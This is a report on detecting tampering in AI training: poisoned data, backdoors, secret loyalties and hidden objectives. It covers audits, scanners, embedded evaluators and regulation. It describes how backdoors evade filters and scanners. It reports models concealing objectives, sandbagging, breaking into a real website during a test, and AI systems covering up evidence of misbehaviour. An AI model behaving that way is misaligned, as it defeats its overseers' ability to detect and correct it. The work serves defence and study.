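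Even with exact replay, a mismatch does not prove tampering. Chips sometimes produce a wrong answer without any warning, and *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) cites a finding by Google that this happens more often than software engineers expect. An auditor who finds a mismatch should repeat the segment on several machines. If the new results match each other but not the log, something went wrong in the original run, and the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether a faulty chip or a dishonest engineer caused it.

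### A faithful record of poisoned training

Exact replay shows that the developer followed the declared procedure on the declared data. If the declared data contained poison, every check succeeds.

These records would not reveal that the contractor had altered the data supplier's examples. The developer would hash the altered data on delivery, sign each transformation, train exactly as declared and deploy the approved weights. An auditor who repeated the entire run would get the same model with the same backdoor. A web page that an outsider wrote to poison a model would pass the same checks. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not remove a model's biases, but they say it can rule out a backdoor that came from undisclosed data.

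Ruling out secret training data is still valuable, because it limits where a tamperer can hide poisoned data. An insider who trains on secret data risks a mismatch when someone replays the run. If the insider poisons the declared data instead, the poison stays in a dataset that nobody can quietly change afterwards, and investigators can re-examine it years later with better methods for detecting it.

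Training records can also help expose an executive who orders extra training to make a model loyal to him. If the staff record the training, an auditor can see it and ask for the data. If they leave it out, the last recorded checkpoint will not lead to the released weights. The executive could still have them record it under a harmless description, so an auditor would have to examine the data as well as the log.

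### Finding the culprit afterwards

Records are most useful once a developer has found a problem. With good records, a developer that finds the contractor's altered examples could look up which supplier delivered them and when, which filters they passed and who approved them. It could then examine everything else from that supplier and find every model trained on its data. It could also restart from the last checkpoint saved before the altered data entered training, which may cost much less than starting again.

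Sometimes the developer knows about the bad behaviour but not which data caused it. It can then test a checkpoint from the middle of the run and repeat the process on the earlier half if the behaviour is present, or the later half if it is absent. With 10,000 checkpoints, the developer would need about 14 tests to find the segment where the behaviour first appeared. This works only if the developer knows how to trigger the behaviour and the behaviour persists once the model has learned it.

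Records can also protect innocent employees by showing that they never handled the altered file. They are less useful for identifying outsiders, since the log for a poisoned web page might contain an address and a date but not the author's name. A signature made with an employee's key is a reason to question that employee, but someone else may have made it using a stolen password.

### What the records cost

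Hashes are tiny and quick to compute. Arun and colleagues hashed a model of 8 billion weights, together with the extra numbers that training requires, in about 15 seconds on a single computer. The time adds up if the developer hashes the model at every step. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21 per cent of the total time, though they expect to reduce this greatly.

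Checkpoints take up far more space. For an 8-billion-weight model, one full checkpoint at the precision Arun and colleagues assume is about 96 gigabytes, so storing 10,000 would take about 960 terabytes. A frontier model would need far more. The developer can save space by keeping fewer checkpoints and recreating the missing ones when an auditor asks for them. Arun and colleagues calculate that with 20 saved checkpoints, finding one disputed step means repeating less than 6 per cent of the run, and with 100 it means repeating about 1 per cent. But a recreated checkpoint matches its logged hash only if training is exactly repeatable.

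Exact repeatability is the largest burden on developers. If it makes training take five times as long, a three-month run would take 15 months, which no developer in a competitive market would accept voluntarily. A regulator could reasonably require hashes, signed logs and a check of the deployed weights now, and wait to require exact replay of pre-training until it becomes less burdensome.

Fine-tuning may be a better place to start with replay, because it uses far less data and a slower method would add little to the total time. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model produces much of its own training material as it goes, so the developer cannot commit to that material in advance. Choi and colleagues say their method does not cover this case.

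Whoever repeats a segment also needs the developer's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests repeating the segment on an isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust. The developer would give the auditor only hashes of the files beforehand, load the files themselves inside the cluster, and let the auditor see only whether the checks succeeded. The cluster would need hardware similar to the developer's, and thieves would have a strong reason to attack it. A developer that fears a rogue employee could avoid exposing its secrets to outsiders by having a separate internal team repeat segments, but outsiders would then have to trust that team.

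## Looking for tampering in the data and in the finished model

Complete records show a developer which data trained its model, but not whether someone poisoned that data. To find out, the developer can search the data or examine the finished model. In experiments on finished models, auditors have found anything from none to nearly all of the hidden behaviours that researchers planted, depending on the behaviour, what the auditors already knew and what they could examine.

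### Filtering the data

Developers filter training data mainly to improve its quality, but they can also filter it for poison. Simple filters apply rules, such as rejecting pages with hidden text. Others use a small language model to measure how unexpected each word is, which can expose a phrase inserted where it does not belong. Developers can also run documents through a trained model and look for a small group that produces unusual activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

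Another AI model can also read and judge the examples. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the conversations they had used to make a model favour a politician. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in different proportions and drew 100 at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. When poisoned conversations made up 12.5 per cent of the mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three was.

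A sample of 100 from these mixtures would contain roughly 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. That may still be good enough, since one confirmed example gives a developer reason to search the rest. But these conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which a reader easily recognises. A subtle flaw in code is harder to spot, and poison in pre-training data would probably be far rarer than 3 per cent.

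### What an accurate filter lets through

If a frontier developer's filter catches 99.9 per cent of 250,000 poisoned documents, the other 250 still go into training. Souly and colleagues found in experiments that 250 were enough to install a backdoor, but their largest model had 13 billion weights, so assuming that 250 would be enough for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

The filter will also reject some clean documents. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a developer might train a model with 5 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of that text, the developer loses 100 billion tokens. It could probably do without them, but at an average of 1,150 tokens per document, they amount to about 87 million clean documents, rejected along with the 249,750 poisoned ones. Only about one rejected document in 350 would be poisoned, and there would be too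 many to check by hand.

| Share of innocent text wrongly rejected | Innocent text lost | Innocent documents rejected | Poisoned share of all rejected documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 billion tokens | 8.7 million | 1 in 36 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion tokens | 87 million | 1 in 350 |
| 1% | 1 trillion tokens | 870 million | 1 in 3,500 |

The developer could therefore discard a lot of poison without noticing an attempted attack. The developer would also find it hard to tell whether the discarded text mattered. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many filters detect poison well in controlled settings but reject too much good data at full scale.

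Using several filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two filters that each catch 99 per cent of poisoned documents would together let through only 25 of the 250,000 if their errors were independent. In practice, a document that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Each extra filter also rejects more harmless text.

Filtering is more manageable in post-training, where Olmo 3's developers used 2.1 million worked examples. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those would produce 21,000 false alarms. A developer could have a stronger AI model re-examine the flagged examples, then pass the most suspicious to people. Insiders and contractors are also more likely to have access to this smaller collection than to other training data, so it makes sense to check it more strictly than web text.

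Filters have a more basic limit, since some poisoned data has passed a filter that knew exactly what to look for.

### Testing a filter with known-bad samples

A developer can plant known-bad samples to measure a filter's accuracy and to check whether somebody has weakened it. If the developer plants 3,000 and the filter catches them all, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 samples of that kind. If a filter that normally misses about one in every 1,000 planted samples starts missing 10, the developer should find out what changed.

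The people who maintain the filter should not know which samples others have planted, because a dishonest maintainer could make the filter catch those samples. The developer needs a list of the planted samples' hashes so that it can remove, before training begins, any that get through the filter.

A good result shows only that the filter catches poison resembling the planted samples. A filter might catch every planted document containing an obvious backdoor trigger and still miss a disguised one. The test is useful to a regulator mainly because it produces a number that the developer can report and an outsider can check, whereas a statement that the developer "filters its data" doesn't show how well the filtering works.

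### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for a particular model behaviour. The software estimates how much learning from each example changed the weights in a way that made the behaviour more likely, then ranks the examples by this estimate. The developer can check the ranking by training a small model with and without the highest-ranked examples and comparing the results.

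Suppose the developer whose contractor altered its data notices that its model leaves flaws in one company's software. The developer can collect some of the flawed code and look for training examples that made such code more likely, starting with any that mention the company. It already knows what the poisoned data does, so it does not have to search for every possible kind of poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne consider this search easier than general filtering but still list it as an open research problem.

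Estimating the influence of every training document on a frontier model would require an enormous amount of computation. A developer can reduce the work by using saved checkpoints to find the part of training in which a behaviour appeared, then ranking only the documents from that part by influence.

Attribution cannot start until someone has noticed the behaviour, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to approving a model for release.

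### Auditing games

To learn how well people can find hidden behaviour in a model, researchers plant some and ask others to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these auditing games in 2025. They gave a model the objective of producing whatever answers it predicted would get high scores, even mistaken ones, from reward models, which are AI models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. They also trained the model to conceal this objective.

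Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questions never exposed the objective under realistic conditions, but analysis of the model's internal workings could expose it.

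The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from differences in skill. All four also examined the same altered model, so the exercise did not measure how often they would have wrongly flagged an unaltered one. The UK AI Security Institute later ran a game on sandbagging, in which auditors with only black-box access could not reliably identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

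Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They started with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, and trained 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

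The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58 per cent by using another AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool did much better than chat.

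Results also varied with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. This roughly fits the idea that some behaviours show up in many ordinary conversations while others appear only in response to the right question.

Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. This seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who write that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but most of the planted behaviours had no secret trigger, so questioning had a better chance of finding them. The agent also made poor use of the tools' output. In one case, an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general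 questions about coding and puzzles.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. A run could also count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. A model's own report of a fault is weak evidence of tampering, because one tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads.

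### Testing for a particular loyalty

An auditor who suspects that a model has a secret loyalty can test it for loyalty to each principal on a list and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-parameter model after giving the auditor the politician's name and the condition that activated the loyalty. The model showed the loyalty in 18 per cent of the tests, compared with between 4 and 8 per cent when they substituted the names of four other politicians.

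The comparison is essential because an untampered model can also look loyal. In a separate automated audit with the same information, the smallest altered model gave loyal-looking answers in 40 per cent of conversations, while its original version did so in 70 per cent. An auditor who treated such answers as proof of tampering would have mistaken the original for the altered model, though these figures are rough because each model had only 20 conversations.

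Testing every combination of principal and condition soon requires a very large number of conversations. Banerjee's shortlist has about 25 possible principals, so testing each with 200 possible conditions and 20 conversations per combination would take about 100,000 conversations. Adding all technical insiders could raise the number of principals to 2,000 and the number of conversations to 8 million. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend starting with the most plausible threats. A model may still pass the audit if the auditor's list leaves out the real principal or condition. Some models with narrow loyalties have already passed black-box audits.

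### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. Researchers fit it to examples of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then check whether it can separate new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected backdoored "sleeper agent" models in controlled tests. Given one case in which the backdoor was active and one in which it was not, the probes would score the active case higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

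A probe of this kind detects misbehaviour as it happens, so it helps little before release unless a test includes the trigger. It could monitor the model in use, but the developer would have to choose a score at which to raise an alarm. In a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, even a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. It is also unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

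Interpretability research aims to explain what a model's activations mean. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool, break activations into thousands of simpler features, some of which people can recognise as topics or ideas. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, applied this tool to models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. In these models, which had 1 and 8 billion weights, the features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

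The researchers already knew the triggers, so the result shows that a backdoor leaves recognisable traces inside a small model, but not that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a developer that switched off the most suspicious feature would still have to check that the backdoor had stopped working.

### Scanning for backdoors

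Backdoor scanners search for the trigger automatically. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of that data, which often include the poisoned examples and the trigger. It then tests short pieces of these fragments. A piece that contains the trigger draws unusual attention from the model and makes the model's answer unusually predictable. The scanner ranks the pieces by signs like these and gives the auditor a list of likely triggers.

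*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The result is impressive, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes the model write a different flaw into each program is harder to find, and a loyalty with no fixed trigger gives the scanner even less to look for. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences rather than as a "silver bullet".

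Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their alternative compares the suspect model with one the auditor trusts. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both on a wider range of prompts and measure where the models differ. Because the ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, so the differences should be largest on prompts close to the trigger.

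One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The method did not have to find that exact condition, because other prompts about the books also stood out. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the most relevant groups came first, in perfect order. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent was harder, and its ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

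These scores show that the method can direct an auditor's attention, but they don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. Some prompts come first in any ranking, even for a clean model, so a person still has to decide whether they reveal anything. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. But a collection might contain no prompts related to an unusual trigger.

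### Comparing successive checkpoints

A developer looking for tampering has an advantage over an outsider who has only the finished model, because the developer can compare that model with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running the same black-box and white-box tests on every checkpoint.

The developer can also compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent that did this identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. If the developer recorded a stage of training as mathematics but the comparison suggests that its subject was a foreign government, someone should examine the data from that stage.

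Comparing a model with an earlier version works best when the training in between has changed only a few things. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning, the usual method in research, may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop over broader training. The earlier version must also be free of the tampering. If poisoned data entered near the start of pre-training, every useful checkpoint may contain its effects.

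Crude changes to the weights are much easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and that adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's errors. Checking the file against the signed checkpoints would also show that it had changed.

### What a clean result is worth

The published detection and false-alarm rates are difficult to compare, because each experiment planted something different:

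| Test | What the auditors looked for | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | One hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | No clean model in the game |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | No clean models in the set |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 14 behaviours | 58% of runs | No clean models in the set |
| Lamerton and Roger, principal unknown | A narrow loyalty | 0% of responses | 0% |
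| Lamerton and Roger, principal known | A narrow loyalty | At most 17% of responses | 0% |
| Microsoft's scanner | Backdoors | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Several hidden behaviours | Rankings only | No rate reported |

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoored models but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of flagged models would have a backdoor, so a regulator should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of tampering.

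The estimate for a model that passes holds only if any backdoor it has resembles those in the tests, and an attacker who expects a particular scanner may choose a different kind. When testers do not know the principal, passing Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests would hardly change the probability that a model has a loyalty like the one they studied, because altered and unaltered models both passed.

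### The defenders' advantages

Defenders have some advantages. A developer can examine the data and the weights, while an outsider who poisons a web page may see neither. It can also keep old checkpoints and test them again when better methods appear. Forethought adds that the developer can move last, by running new tests or further training after an attacker has finished. The developer can also use far more computing power to search for tampering than most attackers could use to carry it out.

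Forethought thinks these advantages would be strong if a developer audited its models, prevented anyone from swapping them and kept a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Without that record, it expects audits to become unreliable as models grow more capable. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the results of Marks and colleagues' game, in which the teams with access to data and weights succeeded.

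An insider may share many of the developer's advantages, so Forethought suggests letting only a few people know about the audits, as with the filters. But outsiders cannot judge a secret test, so the developer would have to show it to at least some independent auditors in confidence.

### Which check finds what

The checks cover different kinds of tampering and require different access:

| Check | What it can find | What it may miss | Access needed |
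|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Crude or openly harmful poison | Disguised poison | Training data |
| Planted samples | A weak or sabotaged filter | Weaknesses the samples do not test | The filter and the incoming data |
| Data attribution | The source of a known behaviour | Behaviour nobody has noticed | Data, weights and training code |
| Black-box test | Lost ability, political bias, broad loyalties | Backdoors with unknown triggers, narrow loyalties | The model, through questions and answers |
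| Probe | Familiar kinds of misbehaviour while they happen | Behaviour unlike the examples used to build it | Activations, during tests or use |
| Backdoor scanner | Triggers with a fixed response | Flexible backdoors and loyalties | Weights |
| Checkpoint comparison | Changes during a particular stage of training | Tampering already present in both versions | Weights of both versions |

An auditor who can only question the model can check for general sabotage and political bias. To look for backdoors, the auditor should also have the weights, or be able to run approved tests on them inside the developer's systems. To investigate poisoned data, the auditor also needs the data and the earlier checkpoints. Even an auditor who only questions the model can benefit from more than a customer's account, because the most effective tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments had the model continue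 raw text outside its normal chat format, which a public chatbot may not allow.

In the contractor's case, a black-box test would probably miss the flaws unless an auditor happened to ask for work on that company's software. A scanner might also miss them, because the model would write different code each time. The developer's best chance of finding them before release would be to check the supplier's examples carefully, then perhaps compare the model before and after it trained on them. An outside auditor could repeat both checks only with access to the examples and the two checkpoints.

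## Who checks the developer, and what follows a discovery

To look for tampering, outside auditors need training data and checkpoints, which developers usually keep to themselves. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outsiders access to some of this material, but none of the announced assignments is to look for tampering by people. If someone finds tampering, the developer has to work out how far it has spread, and a regulator has to decide how to treat a company that unknowingly broke its promises.

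### Who could do the checking

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own security team | Potentially everything | Knows the systems best | Low, since it answers to the executives | The tamperer may be on the team or in charge of it |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | Depends on who pays and what other business they share | Leaks, mistakes and leniency towards a client |
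| Embedded evaluator | Broad, with agreed exclusions | Strong on model behaviour, weaker on espionage | Moderate, since the company chooses the evaluator | Spies may target or recruit its staff |
| Government institute | Depends on an agreement or a law | Can draw on intelligence agencies | Independent of the company but not of its own state | May leak secrets or protect its government |

The developer's own team can act fastest, because it already has the logs and can suspend an account within minutes. But Banerjee and Aarne think most companies lack the specialised skills needed to counter foreign intelligence services. A security team also cannot easily investigate the executive who sets its budget.

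Outsiders can test how well the team works. In March 2026 a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. The exercises concerned AI agents, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would notice an engineer quietly editing a dataset.

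A private auditor may have commercial reasons to be lenient. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

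Checkers also make mistakes. OpenAI describes an outside test of its models in which a configuration error connected the test environment to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. An auditor looking for tampering should therefore work on copies of the data and weights, without being able to change the originals.

### METR at Anthropic

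In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

METR's team has six members. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For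 example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

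An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, suggests that such access can reveal what outsiders could not establish from a company's public reports alone. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

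But readers could not check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their AI development (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A report on tampering would raise the same problem, since a developer could reasonably call its data suppliers and filters trade secrets. The public would have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though the companies give it free use of their models.

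### OpenAI's narrower programme

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

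Depending on the assignment, these assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data, which is most of what an integrity audit would need. They have less access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

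The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees matter most if an executive is responsible for the tampering. Suppose an executive has told an engineer to add secret examples to a training run, and the engineer wants to tell Apollo. Unless OpenAI has already approved her as a contact, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may still say so publicly.

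OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. If an outsider had deceived a company, the present rules would do little harm there, because the company's leaders would want the engineer to talk.

Neither programme would need much redesign to cover integrity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific claims. A regulator could add the claims that the released weights came from the recorded data and that only people on an agreed list had changed that data. The evaluator would need to be present during training to test these claims well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues against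 testing only the final checkpoint, because a misaligned model might already have tried to poison its successor by then. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

### When the checker is the target

An evaluator that works with several developers may hold confidential information from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year and said it believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information in either.

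In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR had trouble noticing because its own researchers use models so heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, one of which had a flaw that could have exposed a database into which METR had accidentally loaded sensitive model data. The attackers apparently missed the flaw, which an independent researcher found and reported.

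A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its secrets on its own premises and having evaluators work there, as OpenAI plans to do with a secure on-site environment. It can also vet evaluators as strictly as employees with the same access. But if the developer records every file the evaluators open, a dishonest executive can see what they suspect. An independent board member could hold those records instead.

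### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological misuse led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. This is the view of the company being tested, and it concerns dangerous capabilities more than integrity.

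A government institute, whose staff can hold security clearances, could know things that no private auditor would. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service had recruited someone at a data supplier, the institute could tell the developer which examples to inspect first. Under a voluntary agreement, though, the developer decides how much the institute sees.

The institute's own government may also be responsible for the interference. An American institute would find it hard to expose a secret change that American officials had ordered. A British institute might be freer to report it, but would get less access if the developer worried about its secrets leaking. Having institutes from two countries examine the same model would help, provided that both could publish their conclusions.

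### Four ways to enforce security

Checkers need authority as well as access. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: leadership, security requirements, verification or enforcement. They then outlined four approaches for AI:

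| Approach | Who takes part | Main checks | Strongest sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits, government attempts to break in, whistleblower reports | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
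| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of certification, with public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No common system | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements. The first approach would need a law from Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The second would extend the government's existing system for approving cloud services, so it could start sooner, but a developer could avoid it by giving up federal business. The third, an industry body, would understand how developers work but might set easy standards to attract members. Under the fourth, the government would help write standards, share intelligence and give developers access to government security testers and staff vetting.

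Only the first of the four approaches lists whistleblower protection as a check. That is a large advantage if an executive is complicit, because an audit arranged by the company may never reach that person. But RAND designed all four for AI security in general, so anyone adopting one would still have to write requirements for training data and for changes made by people authorized to make them.

### Exercises and shared warnings

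Banerjee and Aarne prefer to begin with voluntary measures. Their first proposal is modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified American exercise in 1997. A National Security Agency team used only public tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences were inadequate, and the findings contributed to the creation of what is now US Cyber Command.

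One proposal for AI is to run two separate exercises, because few teams are skilled at both breaking into training systems and sabotaging models. In the first, intelligence staff would try to get into a developer's training systems. In the second, specialist companies would be given some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model, using a replica of the training system so that a mistake could not ruin a real run. Early rounds would give the attackers every advantage, and later rounds would remove these one at a time to show how much defence is enough.

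The programme would start with one or two volunteers, add two or three more in its second year, and could become compulsory in the third for developers with large federal contracts. Such an exercise tests whether anyone notices an attack, which a review of written procedures cannot do. But Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to run one for poisoned pre-training data, because later training may remove the effect. They would also classify the results and share only anonymised lessons, so customers would not learn which company had done badly.

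Another proposal is a centre, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies could exchange warnings. If one developer found that a contractor had altered its data, the contractor's other customers could check theirs within days. Companies may hesitate to reveal a weakness to their rivals, so the centre would probably have to remove the reporting company's name.

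The other two proposals are voluntary security standards from NIST and new government research programmes. Three programme managers would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and "AI control", or limiting the harm that a possibly compromised model can do while in use.

### Voluntary or mandatory?

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly and change as methods improve. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge. A law might have taken years and required a type of audit that was already out of date. Companies may also speak more freely to evaluators who cannot fine them.

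The objection to voluntary checks is that the company being checked chooses the checker, the questions and the end date. OpenAI's programme shows how a company that writes the terms can narrow a broad promise. An executive who had subverted a model could exclude integrity from the questions, and a developer that feared the results could decline to take part.

Mandatory rules cover reluctant companies and can give a regulator access that no executive can withdraw. They also remove some of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since every developer has to comply. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is free of backdoors, so compulsory audits might produce expensive certificates that provide little assurance. A regulator that collected every developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies.

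A regulator could require developers to keep records, admit evaluators and report tampering without first solving the problem of how to detect it. The regulator could leave the choice of technical tests to evaluators. It would not need to store developers' secrets itself if inspectors examined them at the company.

### Preserving evidence and choosing a safe checkpoint

The contractor described earlier altered a supplier's training examples so that a model would leave flaws in one company's software. The developer released the model in June and found the altered examples in September. Before deleting the bad data and retraining, the developer should copy the data, checkpoints, access logs and approval records to storage that nobody under suspicion can edit. It should also give hashes of the copies to an outside party and keep an isolated copy of the tampered model for later tests.

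Investigators will need more than files, and METR's proposed method for investigating AI incidents includes interviewing employees and studying the conditions of training as well as reading transcripts. METR also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advises developers to protect their monitoring tools. The developer should not let the suspect model, or any model trained on its output, search the logs.

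The developer then needs to find a checkpoint it can still trust. Suppose the earliest altered example found dates from April, but the contractor began working on the data in January. The developer should treat everything the contractor could have changed since January as suspect, because earlier changes may have gone undetected. If pre-training finished in December, the base model is probably safe from this contractor. If the contractor had an accomplice with wider access, the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

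### Withdrawing and repairing the model

The developer can then repeat post-training from the safe base model. Training the tampered model further would be quicker, but it may leave the backdoor in place but dormant.

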